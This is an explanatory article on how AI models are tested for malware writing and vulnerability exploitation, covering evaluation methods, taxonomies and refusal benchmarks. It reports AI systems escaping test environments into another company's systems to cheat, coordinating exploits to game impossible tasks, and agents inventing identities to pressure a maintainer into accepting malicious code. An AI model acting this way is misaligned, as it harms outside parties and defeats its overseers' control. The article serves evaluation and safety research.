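# Malware writing and vulnerability exploitation as dangerous capabilities in AI evaluations: definitions, dual use, and the distinction between capability and application

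## Background: how AI models are tested for offensive cyber skills

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for offensive cyber skills, which are the skills people use to break into, spy on or damage computer systems. A few public bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), do the same. A strong result counts as a sign of a dangerous capability, meaning something a model can do that could enable severe harm if someone misused it or if the model acted against its operators' wishes. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published a safety framework that covers advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

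The tests use terms from computer security, which have narrower meanings in that field than in the news. A made-up example shows how the terms relate to each other.

### From a flaw to harm

Suppose an accountancy firm uses a program to read documents. Each document starts with a label that gives its number of pages, and the program sets aside enough memory for that many pages before loading them. The program doesn't check whether the label is correct. If a document has more pages than its label says, the program writes the extra pages into the part of memory where it keeps its own instructions.

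The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in a system that lets someone do what the system should prevent. It may cause no harm for years, because ordinary files have correct labels. As long as the program's maintainers do not know about it, it is also called a zero-day, because they have had zero days to fix it. The term does not indicate how severe the flaw is. Once the maintainers find out and publish a repair, the flaw is no longer a zero-day, but it remains exploitable on every computer whose owner has not installed the update.

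Suppose a security researcher suspects that a program mishandles files with a wrong label. The researcher makes such a file and opens it, and the program crashes. That file is a proof of concept (PoC), a minimal input or procedure showing that a vulnerability is real and reachable. All anyone gains from the crash is knowledge of the flaw. The maintainers can open the same file after the repair to check whether the program still crashes.

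An exploit is code or a procedure that turns a vulnerability into an unauthorised result. In the accountant's case, an attacker arranges the document's extra pages so that what spills over is a working set of instructions. The program carries them out, and the attacker gains control of the accountant's computer. Getting from a crash to a working exploit can take a lot of additional skill.

An exploit may install malware, which is software that acts against the interests of the owner or user of the system it runs on, such as a program that copies a firm's tax records to a stranger. Malware and exploits can also be used separately. A persuasive email may get an accountant to install malware by hand, and an intruder can use an exploit to read one file and leave. The same model can therefore get quite different results on tests of malware writing and exploitation.

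*Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra developed a chain of exploits against a well-protected web browser. Once the browser opened a single file, the chain ran commands on the host computer.

### The attack chain

Breaking into a single computer is rarely an intruder's final goal, so security specialists describe an attack as a chain of stages, from gathering information on the target to the final effect. The best-known version, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, has seven stages. For an attacker who wants an accounting firm's tax records, reconnaissance means learning which document reader the firm uses and who opens attachments there. In weaponisation, the attacker prepares a malicious document, and in delivery, emails it to an accountant. Exploitation happens when the accountant opens the file. Installation leaves malware on the machine in a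 form that survives a restart, and command and control gives the attacker a connection for sending it further orders. In the last stage, called "actions on objectives", the attacker carries out the original aim, such as taking the tax records. MITRE ATT&CK is a much more detailed catalogue of the tactics and techniques that real intruders use.

Defenders like the scheme because each stage gives them a chance to stop the attack. People who test AI models can also use it to find gaps in their tests. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They concluded that evaluators paid a great deal of attention to exploitation but too little to reconnaissance, evading detection and persistence (keeping a foothold after getting in). The model they tested, Gemini 2.0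 Flash, is long out of date, but their criticism of test coverage does not depend on its scores.

They also argue that the main danger is AI making an expensive stage of an attack cheap. Finding a zero-day can take an expert months, and such costs have limited complex attacks to well-funded groups. On this view, a model could be impressive at a stage that was never expensive and add little risk, while modest help at an expensive stage might matter a lot.

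### What each test requires of a model

The test that takes the fewest resources is a question benchmark, in which a model answers multiple-choice or open questions about security and a program or an expert marks the answers. Anyone can repeat the test on another model and compare the results. It measures knowledge, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that it becomes less informative over time, because the questions leak into training data or models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them.

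A capture-the-flag exercise (CTF) is a security puzzle in which the model must act to find a hidden string of characters, the "flag". For example, an evaluator might put the flawed document reader on an isolated machine and place the flag in a file that only the machine's owner can open. The model gets a copy of the reader and perhaps a hint, and it passes if it reports the string. Marking requires no judgement, which is presumably part of the format's appeal. AISI grades its own CTFs from tasks for a technical non-expert up to tasks for an expert. A model in a CTF has an advantage over a real attacker, because the exercise guarantees that a route to the flag exists. Its training data may also include a published solution.

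CTFs test skills one at a time, but a real intrusion involves dozens of connected steps. To test whether a model can carry out a multi-step attack, evaluators build cyber ranges, simulated networks that it can attack safely. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a range named The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Evaluators count completed steps as well as finished attacks, so they can see how far a failing model got. Academic groups have also begun to build ranges for general use. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from Fudan University, offers eight simulated company networks with a total of 156 internal machines.

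Of these tests, ranges are the closest to a real intrusion, but they still differ from one considerably. AISI's ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, so they do not test the malicious document or the email that delivers it. The versions AISI used in the spring of 2026 had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI therefore took a success to show only that a model could attack a small, weakly defended company network once inside, and did not draw conclusions about how it would perform against a well-defended one.

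An uplift study measures how much a model improves an actor's chances, speed or scale, whereas the tests above measure the model alone. One group attempts a security task with the model's help, another with a search engine or other existing tools, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Such studies are slower to run than automated tests, but they come closer to measuring what a developer wants to know about human misuse.

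### What a model could do, and whether it would

A model that breaks into every machine in a cyber range has done what the evaluator told it to do, which doesn't show whether it would do so in other circumstances. The standard statement of this distinction is in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They told developers to assess the extent of a model's capability to cause extreme harm and of its propensity to do so. Cyber offence came first in their table of dangerous capabilities. Evidence about propensity has to come from other tests, which they called alignment evaluations.

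*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field, gives the example of a model that can write malicious code on request but never does so otherwise. Evaluators would need to test its coding to find the skill and examine a record of its everyday conduct to find the restraint. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model that obediently helps a criminal is dangerous without being misaligned (departing from what its users intend). A misaligned model, on the other hand, may be too weak to do much damage.

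Shevlane and colleagues recommend, as a cautious rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Developers then have to demonstrate that the model behaves well. The rule explains why so much testing focuses on capability, even for models that seem well behaved.

OpenAI has since adapted ExploitGym, a capability test, to measure propensity. In the original test, a model receives a known vulnerability and has to write a working exploit. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking the test had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. OpenAI then surrounded the hardest ExploitGym tasks with decoys to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure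 instead of doing its assigned work. The older GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI cautions in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

### Safeguards off, tools supplied

The skill tests described so far are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when it tries. A safeguard evaluation measures whether the model, or the filters around it, declines harmful requests. This overlaps with propensity, but a filter can block an answer that the model would have given. On OpenAI's set of cyber "jailbreaks", prompts that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers need that figure, but it doesn't measure how much damage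 Astra could help with in the remaining cases.

To measure what a model can do, evaluators turn its safeguards off, because a refusal is otherwise easy to mistake for inability. The error can be large. In a biology test in OpenAI's system card, Astra scored 63 per cent on laboratory troubleshooting questions, but 90 per cent when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer. The expert baseline was 80 per cent, so whether Astra passed it depended on how refusals were counted. For some of the biology tests, OpenAI also used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which avoids the problem because it lacks the usual refusals. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test models before and after adding safety measures, and again close to release, since late training can change the results.

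Turning off refusals is only part of what evaluators call elicitation, which means bringing out everything a model can do. Evaluators also give the model a command line, standard security tools, and software that lets it act, see the result and act again, as a real attacker would. They also limit how long the model may work, measured in tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limits short tasks to 2.5 million tokens, which makes models from different years comparable but, as AISI acknowledges, understates what recent ones can do. On its cyber ranges, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected that a higher limit would have improved performance further.

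Grey and Segerie write that dangerous-capability evaluations give upper bounds on risk, while OpenAI calls its own scores a lower bound on what its models can do. Evaluators aim for an upper bound but actually get a lower one, because a success proves that the model has the skill, while a failure may mean only that nobody found the right prompt or allowed enough time. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did much better when prompted to reason step by step. Low scores should therefore be trusted less than high ones, at least when the model could not have memorised the answers.

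Strong elicitation carries risks, as AISI's *Incident Report* shows. In July 2026, AISI ran a range challenge 122 times across several models, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Some of the runs had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs with the necessary instructions. AISI designed the test to measure the models' capabilities, but it also produced unintended evidence of how they would behave.

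### The position in late 2026

These distinctions mattered less when models still failed the hard tests. In the spring of 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's ranges, and in September OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the top cyber level of its safety framework. As a result, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, restricted its most advanced cyber functions to selected testers, and warned that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defenders' work.

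Much therefore depends on what counts as cyber offence, which is unsettled. It could begin with a file that crashes a document reader, with an exploit, or only with theft. It is also unclear how the category should handle dual use, since the same skill has both legitimate and harmful uses, and a researcher and a thief may need the same file. Finally, "cyber offence" may not name a capability at all, but only an application, meaning the use of general coding skill for a particular purpose, on a particular target, by a particular actor.

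## What the category of cyber offence includes and leaves out

In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues defined cyber offence by describing five things a model with that capability could do: find vulnerabilities, write code that exploits them, make good decisions after getting into a system, evade detection, and plant bugs in code for later use. Evaluators still test for most of these abilities, but later classifications draw the category's boundary in different places, mostly because they use different criteria for inclusion.

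### The 2023 definition, clause by clause

A model can find a vulnerability or write an exploit for it without attacking anyone, so the first two clauses apply whether the request comes from a thief or the program's maintainers. Both clauses cover flaws in hardware and data as well as software.

The clause on decisions covers a model that is already inside a system or network. Apart from exploits, the entry doesn't cover how an attacker gets in, omitting both reconnaissance and the delivery of a malicious email. The clause on evasion covers hiding from human defenders and security software while still pursuing a specific objective. An evaluator can't test that on code alone, because somebody or something has to be looking for the model. AISI's spring 2026 ranges had no active defenders, so they left part of the 2023 definition untested.

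The last clause, in which a coding assistant could insert subtle bugs for someone to exploit later, is unusual because the model creates a vulnerability instead of finding one, and the victim is its own user. A planted bug is an act of cyber offence only because of the intention behind it. Every model that writes code sometimes writes an exploitable bug by accident, and that bug may look exactly like a planted one.

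Shevlane and colleagues called their list of dangerous capabilities non-exhaustive and headed the descriptions "could include", so a skill's absence does not always mean that they intended to exclude it. They deliberately left out generically useful skills, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, though they acknowledged that these could matter for the dangers they had in mind. They also gave deception, persuasion and long-horizon planning their own entries, separate from cyber-offence. An attacker may still need these skills. Shevlane and colleagues thought that the riskiest scenarios would combine several dangerous capabilities, and that a user could sometimes supply one that the model lacked.

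More strangely, the cyber-offence entry does not name malware. The only malware in the table is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and it appears under "self-proliferation" as a way for a model to earn money for computing power. The clause on exploit code covers some malware, but a program that records an employee's typing need not exploit any software flaw if the employee installs it by hand. Read strictly, the definition excludes that program. Shevlane and colleagues probably did not intend this, since they were writing a short illustration, but anyone who uses the entry as a checklist will leave out such programs too.

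### Irregular's taxonomy

Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a testing company that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026). Its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* (version 1.1, April 2025) sets out the categories behind its tests. The taxonomy is based on a distinction between capabilities and domains. A capability is the ability to apply security knowledge and know-how to achieve a goal, and a domain is the environment in which someone applies it. Reconnaissance is a capability, for example, but studying a company from the outside is very different work from exploring its network after breaking in. A model could be good at one and poor at the other, so a score from a single environment is weak evidence about the capability in general.

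Irregular lists five main capabilities: reconnaissance, tool and malware development, tool use, operational security, and "infection vectors". Operational security means staying hidden during an operation and hard to trace after someone discovers it. Infection vectors are ways of getting in, from software exploits to tricking an employee. Irregular also lists "strengths", which let an attacker attack far more targets or get into well-defended ones. One of these is access to a software company's internal documents, which isn't a skill.

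This definition of a capability is not specific to offence. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders privileged access to AI, applies it to defensive work such as analysing malware and hunting for intruders. The taxonomy is offensive only because of the five capabilities Irregular chose to list.

Irregular leaves out general coding skill, while accepting that it probably correlates strongly with cyber capability. It gives three reasons:

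- There is no clear place to stop. If coding belongs in the category because attackers need it, someone could argue that proficiency in English belongs there too.
- Cyber tests already exercise coding indirectly. A model that receives a large pile of network recordings and configuration files, for instance, will do best if it writes a program to read them.
- The industry pays enough attention to coding already.

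Only the first of these is about what cyber offence is. The other two are about how to divide up the work of testing, and the third would no longer apply if the industry lost interest in coding tests. The second also creates a problem for interpreting results. If a cyber test exercises coding indirectly, a model can fail it through bad coding, and its score is then a poor measure of the distinct security skill that Irregular wanted to isolate. Irregular does keep malware development in the taxonomy, despite the overlap with coding.

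It also leaves out planning and orchestration because they are not unique to security, although it observes that weakness in them often holds models back. However, the network simulations on Irregular's evaluation platform do test whether a model can analyse its surroundings, plan actions and react when circumstances change. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the AI model Beam used 40 challenges from an Irregular suite that tests individual skills and 10 from another that tests long operations, in which planning presumably matters a great deal.

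Beam's developers also define the risk more broadly than they test for it. Their definition covers a severe attack on critical infrastructure, or a general shift that gives attackers the advantage over defenders. They keep malware source code out of the training data, but they measure only autonomous vulnerability discovery, which they treat as a proxy for the rest.

### The industry's list and the attackers' catalogue

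The Frontier Model Forum took a more practical approach in February 2026 and listed six skills that evaluators currently test: reconnaissance, social engineering (deceiving people into compromising their own security), generating malicious code, discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, using tools, and network operations. These skills overlap a lot. Using tools can include finding and exploiting vulnerabilities with them, and network operations include reconnaissance. One successful run on a cyber range could therefore count towards four of the six. The overlap does no harm in a survey of current tests, but adding up a model's results across the six skills would count some successes several times.

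In *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024), Anurin, Ng and colleagues had the more ambitious aim of representing every skill relevant to cyber offence. They used the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which groups attackers' behaviour into tactics (the immediate aims of a step, such as keeping access to a machine) and techniques (ways of achieving those aims). The version they used had 14 tactics and 637 techniques and sub-techniques. They wrote 15 challenges as a sample.

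Sorting tasks by attack step brings in some ordinary ones. In the "persistence" challenge, the model adds a login key to a machine, connects and reads a file. In the "exfiltration" challenge, it downloads a large file over a slow connection and computes a checksum, a short code that identifies the file's contents. System administrators routinely do both. The tasks count as cyber offence only because an intruder would do the same things at those steps of an attack.

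The benchmark also covers less than its aim suggests. None of the challenges in its table is labelled "resource development", the ATT&CK tactic that includes writing malware. One challenge requires the model to write a program that behaves differently when an analyst examines it, a trick that malware authors use, but no challenge has the model write a complete piece of malware.

The catalogue has changed since then. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April release split "defense evasion" into "stealth" and "defense impairment", bringing the number of tactics to 15. By October, MITRE had 706 techniques and sub-techniques for company networks, including new ones that involve AI. Evaluators who borrow these categories benefit from MITRE's record of real attacks, but they have to keep revising their tests. They may also miss a method that suits an AI model but that no human intruder has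 used, since ATT&CK describes what attackers have already done.

Researchers still use ATT&CK to describe the coverage of new benchmarks. *CritBench* (2026) has 81 tasks set in digital electricity substations and maps them to ATT&CK's separate catalogue for industrial systems. In the easier levels, the model mostly explores its environment. Tasks that require it to evade defences or manipulate the physical process appear at the harder levels.

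All of these schemes include exploiting vulnerabilities. They differ on much of the rest:

| | Shevlane and colleagues | Irregular | Frontier Model Forum | 3CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing malware | Not named | Yes | Yes | One related trick |
| Phishing | Under deception and persuasion | Yes, as a way in | Yes | Technical part only |
| Evading detection | Yes | Yes | Within network operations | Yes |
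| Planting bugs in software | Yes | As a domain (supply chains) | Not named | No |
| General coding | Not named | Excluded | Only among its benchmarks | No |
| Planning | Separate entry | Excluded | Within network operations | No category |
| Breaking encryption | Not named | A "strength" | Within vulnerability discovery | No |
| Knowledge of attacks | Not named | Excluded | Yes | No |

### Skill, stage and purpose

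Much of the disagreement comes from using three principles to decide what counts as cyber offence. On the skill principle, a task counts if it takes know-how specific to breaking into or damaging computer systems. Irregular mostly follows this principle, so it leaves out coding and English. On the stage principle, a task counts if it is a step in an attack, even if the work is ordinary, as with 3CB's file download. On the purpose principle, a task counts if someone does it to cause harm or gain unauthorised access. The planted bug in the 2023 definition counts only on this principle, and so does the Frontier Model Forum's "malicious code", since a program that encrypts files can be either ransomware or a backup tool.

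No scheme uses only one principle. Irregular's operational security includes hiding the identity of whoever carried out an attack, which makes sense only if an attack has taken place. 3CB sorts its tasks by stage but describes them as samples of skill. A core case, such as writing a working exploit and using it to steal tax records, counts as cyber offence under all three principles, so the choice between them hardly matters there.

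They can also lead people to sort the same puzzle differently. *CRAKEN* (2025), a paper on an AI agent for solving CTFs, sorts an existing set of puzzles by ATT&CK technique and puts nine under "weaken encryption". In ATT&CK, this technique means tampering with a network device to weaken its encryption. In a typical cryptography puzzle, the solver instead has to recover the contents of something already encrypted. That takes mathematical skill and no tampering, so a high score on such puzzles would be poor evidence that a model could carry out the technique.

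### Phishing and scams

A phishing email can be the first step of an intrusion, so it belongs in a category that covers every stage of an attack. But writing one mostly takes skill at persuasion, which people can have without knowing about computers, so Shevlane and colleagues cover phishing under deception and persuasion. Irregular groups it with software exploits because it defines an infection vector as gaining access by making some part of a system behave in an unintended way, and under that definition the person deceived is part of the system.

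3CB includes phishing as a stage but removes the persuasion. Its fictional target opens every link that arrives by email, so the model only has to send one and be ready for the target to visit it. A model could pass without being able to write convincingly. The Frontier Model Forum describes nearly the opposite test, in which evaluators simulate a conversation to see whether the model can persuade a victim to download a malicious attachment or reveal sensitive information. A report could list both results under "phishing", although the tests measure almost entirely different skills.

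A scammer who persuades a pensioner by phone to transfer money need not break into anything. Under the skill and stage principles this is fraud, and using a telephone doesn't make it a cyber offence. Meta nevertheless counts widespread fraud among its cyber outcomes, which only the purpose principle could justify, and then only if the purpose is harm in general. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead places fraud in a separate category for collusion, in which several AI agents use social engineering and impersonation to get money or sensitive information.

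It is probably best to count phishing as cyber offence when it leads to access to a system, and to test the persuasion and the technical work separately. Fraud that doesn't involve breaching a system's security fits better in the persuasion category.

### General coding

Irregular excludes coding, but the Frontier Model Forum's table of offensive cyber benchmarks includes SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix problems that users have reported in public software projects. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all cite it. The Forum suggests that a company could use such scores to judge how feasible a particular threat is.

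There is some sense in this, because Liu and colleagues found that models' success on CTFs correlated strongly with general reasoning ability. But a test can help predict cyber skill without measuring it. If everything that predicted success in an attack counted as cyber offence, reasoning would count too, and the category would soon include most of what a capable model does. Irregular's worry about English proficiency applies fully here. The benchmark is useful as an early sign that a model needs closer testing, but it is confusing to call it an offensive cyber test.

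### Breaking encryption

The Frontier Model Forum counts breaking encryption algorithms among the skills for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Irregular treats the ability to break AES or RSA, two standard methods that protect much of the world's data, as one of its strengths. They disagree less than they seem to, because "breaking encryption" can refer to two very different achievements.

One kind of cryptographic work is finding a mistake in a particular system. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes an expert-level task involving a service that checks digital signatures with a custom scheme. The model has to work out the mathematics, find the flaw and forge signatures. This is vulnerability research with harder mathematics than usual, so under the skill principle it counts as cyber offence with little doubt. Frontier models can now do some of this work. Irregular's *Frontier Model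 Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* lists the analysis of custom-made cryptography among the tasks that models previously failed under its test conditions.

Breaking AES or RSA themselves would be a mathematical discovery that would endanger everyone who relies on them at once. A researcher who did it on paper, perhaps only out of curiosity, would have attacked nobody and reached no stage of an attack, but the result would transform what attackers could do. Irregular's separate list handles this case better than the Forum's list does, because a model's success on cryptography puzzles is little evidence that it could break a standard method.

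### Answering questions about attacks

Irregular measures practical skill and excludes knowledge. The 2023 definition also emphasises practical skill, since its verbs all describe actions: discover, write, evade and insert. The Frontier Model Forum, however, counts a model's knowledge of offensive subjects, and many of the benchmarks it lists consist of questions. Microsoft assigns the lowest of its four risk levels to a model that answers questions about threats but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack.

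For a model acting alone, Irregular seems right to exclude knowledge. Explaining how a kind of attack works takes much less ability than carrying it out, and a test that requires the model to carry out the attack will usually also show whether it has the knowledge. The case for excluding knowledge is weaker when a person carries out the attack. As Shevlane and colleagues pointed out, users can supply abilities that a model lacks, and an intruder with practical skill may need only an explanation of an unfamiliar system. A student preparing for an exam may ask for the same explanation. The stage and purpose principles distinguish the two requests by facts about the person asking, which can't be learned from the model's answer.

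### A model that leaves its test environment

Shevlane and colleagues classify breaking out of a local environment under self-proliferation, even when the model does it by exploiting a vulnerability. Other schemes make a similar division. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), cyber offence and loss of control are two of the four systemic risks singled out in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Beam's developers also report on cyber offence and loss of control separately. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists self-replication under "autonomy skills", apart from the cyber results, and Liu and colleagues test escape scenarios as part of self-replication.

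The division makes sense for classifying why a model acted, but it works less well for classifying skills, as the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed. According to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability, gained higher privileges and moved from system to system. Almost any list of offensive skills would include these steps, and each has a place in the attack chain.

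Purpose is harder to determine. OpenAI had asked the models to write exploits, but not to break into another company so that they could cheat. CSIS also cites a timeline of events from some weeks earlier, when models in training were mistakenly given impossible tasks. The models used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat, although nobody had told them to conduct cyber operations. A purpose principle based only on what human users want would miss such cases.

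CSIS treats the Hugging Face incident as an example of both dangerous capability and misalignment, which seems the only sensible way to count it. The incident belongs in the cyber results because an intrusion into a real company's systems is stronger evidence of capability than any test on a cyber range can provide. It also belongs under loss of control because nobody had asked for the intrusion.

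## Malware writing as a test

A tester can check whether an exploit works by running it and seeing whether it gives control of the machine. There is no such check for malware, because its definition depends on the interests of the owner or user, which a program's instructions rarely reveal. Meta's researchers ran into this problem when they built CyberSecEval, a series of security tests for language models that began in 2023. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) observed in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* that code alone is neither malicious nor benign. Their example was a script that encrypts a user's home directory, which could protect that user's privacy or form part of a ransomware operation.

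### Three pairs of programs

Disk encryption and ransomware both read files, scramble them with a secret key and replace the originals. The difference is that the owner of the files runs disk encryption and keeps the key, while an attacker runs ransomware on someone else's files and keeps the key until the victim pays. A grader who sees only the encryption routine can't tell which program it came from. The complete program may contain better evidence, such as a ransom note, or code that sends the key to a remote server and erases the local copy. But many companies also store recovery keys for their employees' laptops on a central server, in case someone forgets a password. Only the note is hard to explain as part of a legitimate program, and an attacker could write it separately.

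A remote administration tool lets a technician control a computer from elsewhere, and a backdoor does the same for an intruder. Both typically start with the machine, accept commands over the network and have wide privileges. The technician has the firm's permission, and the tool normally appears in the list of installed software. A backdoor usually hides, for instance under a false name, and a grader can see the code that does this. Hiding is good evidence of malware, though some workplace monitoring software also hides so that employees won't switch it off. Intruders can also install an ordinary commercial remote administration product, and a grader then can't tell their copy from a legitimate one by inspecting the code, because the two are identical.

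Some accessibility software reads every keystroke in every application, for example to ignore repeated presses by someone whose hands shake. A spying program reads the same keystrokes, stores them and sends them to somebody else. This pair is easier to tell apart than the other two because a grader can look for the storing and sending, although a typing aid that learns a user's habitual errors also has to store something. It is harder to decide whose consent counts. If an employer secretly installs a keystroke logger on a company laptop, the owner has agreed and the user hasn't. A definition of malware can cover this program only if it protects users as well as owners.

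Of the three differences, concealment is the one a grader can most often see in the code. The target usually depends on where someone runs the program. Consent matters most to the classification, but it is an agreement between people and leaves little trace in the code. For example, a client may pay a security firm to test its defences by installing a well-hidden backdoor on its network. That program has the function and concealment of malware but serves the network owner's interests. Lawmakers who want to ban hacking tools face the same difficulty.

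### Putting the purpose in the prompt

Since the code is poor evidence of its purpose, test designers usually state the purpose in the request. Bhatt and colleagues focused on intent and tested whether models would go along with openly malicious requests. The Frontier Model Forum instead describes "malicious code generation" tests by what the code does. Its examples include encrypting files, copying data out of a system, setting up keyloggers and flooding a service with traffic.

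The first two of these describe lawful programs and malware equally well, so a prompt that asks only for the behaviour tests ordinary programming. If the prompt adds that the files belong to a victim, the programming is no harder, but a model with its usual safeguards may refuse. With the safeguards off, as in a capability evaluation, the stated purpose makes little difference to the result. This is probably why most public tests of malware writing have ended up testing refusal.

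Models can also write harmful code when the user doesn't want it. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes a set of 1,559 innocent-looking developer requests that led four commercial models to write code containing links to scam sites. In a larger group of models, the rate ranged from 12.7 to 43.8 per cent. The models had presumably picked up the links in training. A test that checks for malice in the prompt would miss all of these cases.

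### Whether a model agrees

The first CyberSecEval, now of historical interest, had 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten categories of attacker behaviour from MITRE ATT&CK. Seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families answered each prompt three times. A program checked for refusals, and two other models judged whether the remaining answers would help an attacker. The researchers then checked 465 answers by hand. Of the answers the automated system had flagged as helpful to an attacker, 94 per cent were, and it had flagged 84 per cent of all the helpful ones. The seven models complied with about half of the requests (the paper gives both 52 and 53 per cent).

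Nobody ran the code. Models that specialised in coding complied more often. Bhatt and colleagues suspected that this was because these models were better able to comply, and possibly because they had received less safety training. If ability was part of the reason, this test of willingness partly measured skill.

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models would attack their own code interpreter, the environment in which they run the code they write. Models complied with between 13 and 47 per cent of requests to do so. Bhatt and colleagues also acknowledged that many prompts in the test of whether models help with cyberattacks could be read as either safe or unsafe, and they added a measure of how often models refuse harmless prompts.

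Other researchers have built their own prompt sets. Young and Moody review thirteen, all of which test refusal. In RMCBench, from 2024, eleven models refused 40 per cent of requests to write malicious code from a description, but only 12 per cent when given existing code to work on. In MalwareBench, from 2025, 29 models refused 61 per cent of plain requests and 40 per cent after the researchers disguised them. Figures from different sets can't be compared, because the sets differ in their prompts, lists of malware types and ways of labelling answers. None of the thirteen includes a standard statistic for how well raters agreed on the refusal labels.

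Many sets also mix requests for a working program with requests for an explanation. In *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, Young and Moody (2026) separated the two by having five AI models sort 3,133 prompts from four benchmarks. The models agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.876 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the final bank has 1,554 requests for code. However, the models only decided whether each prompt asked for code or for knowledge. The judgement that the code would be malicious came from the source benchmarks, so the high kappa doesn't show that raters can agree on what malware is.

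The distinction does seem to affect how models behave. In unpublished tests that Young and Moody mention in their review, thirteen coding models refused nearly all requests for harmful knowledge but were more willing to write the corresponding programs. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. This is odd, because an attacker can run a finished program immediately but still has to do the work after reading an explanation.

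Meta kept the attack-help test in CyberSecEval 4, which also measures whether a model can repair vulnerabilities automatically. In April 2026, Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, published a small run of an adapted version, using 23 of the 1,000 prompts. Its *CyberSecEval 4* reports that GPT-5.4 refused none of the prompts, and the judging model classified eight of its answers as malicious. GPT-5.4 mini also refused none, but only one of its answers was judged malicious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused ten, and eight of its answers were judged malicious. The sample is too small to rank the models, but the results do reveal a weakness in the score. A model can do well by refusing, by steering the user towards something safe, or by writing code too poor to help anyone.

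### Whether the code works

A few benchmarks have tried to grade the program itself. RedCode-Gen (2024) prompted AI agents to write harmful software from eight malware families and, as Young and Moody report, scored the results with VirusTotal, a service that checks a file with many antivirus scanners. GPT-4 and other capable models produced the more sophisticated software. But a program that no scanner recognised would look harmless under this method, and skilled malware authors try to evade scanners.

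JAWS-Bench, from October 2025, goes further and checks whether the code runs. It grades each attempt in four stages: whether the agent complied, whether the answer achieved the attack's aim, whether the code was free of syntax errors, and whether it ran. Starting from an empty workspace, the seven models tested accepted 61 per cent of the requests on average, but only 27 per cent of requests resulted in code that ran from start to finish. Counting every accepted request as working malware would therefore have more than doubled the true figure.

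Other tasks in JAWS-Bench gave the agent a malicious project of several files with one function missing. About 75 per cent of these attempts succeeded, and 32 per cent of the outputs were ready to deploy. Those results are harder to interpret because another AI model had already written most of the malicious program. Filling in a missing function shows that a model is willing to help and can read someone else's code, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could have designed the program.

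### Whether it gives attackers anything new

Attackers already have plenty of malware. MCGTest, another of the prompt sets in Young and Moody's review, draws on an analysis of 21,959 malicious-code repositories on the software-sharing site GitHub. A model that writes a common keystroke logger on request has failed a refusal test, but the user could already have downloaded one. A refusal rate gives that failure the same weight as help with a new and sophisticated program.

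The Frontier Model Forum's advice on dangerous capabilities is better on this point. It recommends testing whether a model can develop "complex malware", or help someone do so, significantly better than other available resources can. That requires an uplift study, and published uplift studies have mostly measured other skills.

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, an early example from Meta, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) gave 62 employees, half of them security experts, one hacking challenge without AI and another with Llama 3 405B. Novices completed 22 per cent more phases with the model and experts 6 per cent fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant. The researchers also ran 85 simulations of a ransomware attack in which Llama 3 models acted alone, and every attempt at exploitation failed. These simulations tested whether the models could break into a machine, not whether they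 could write ransomware.

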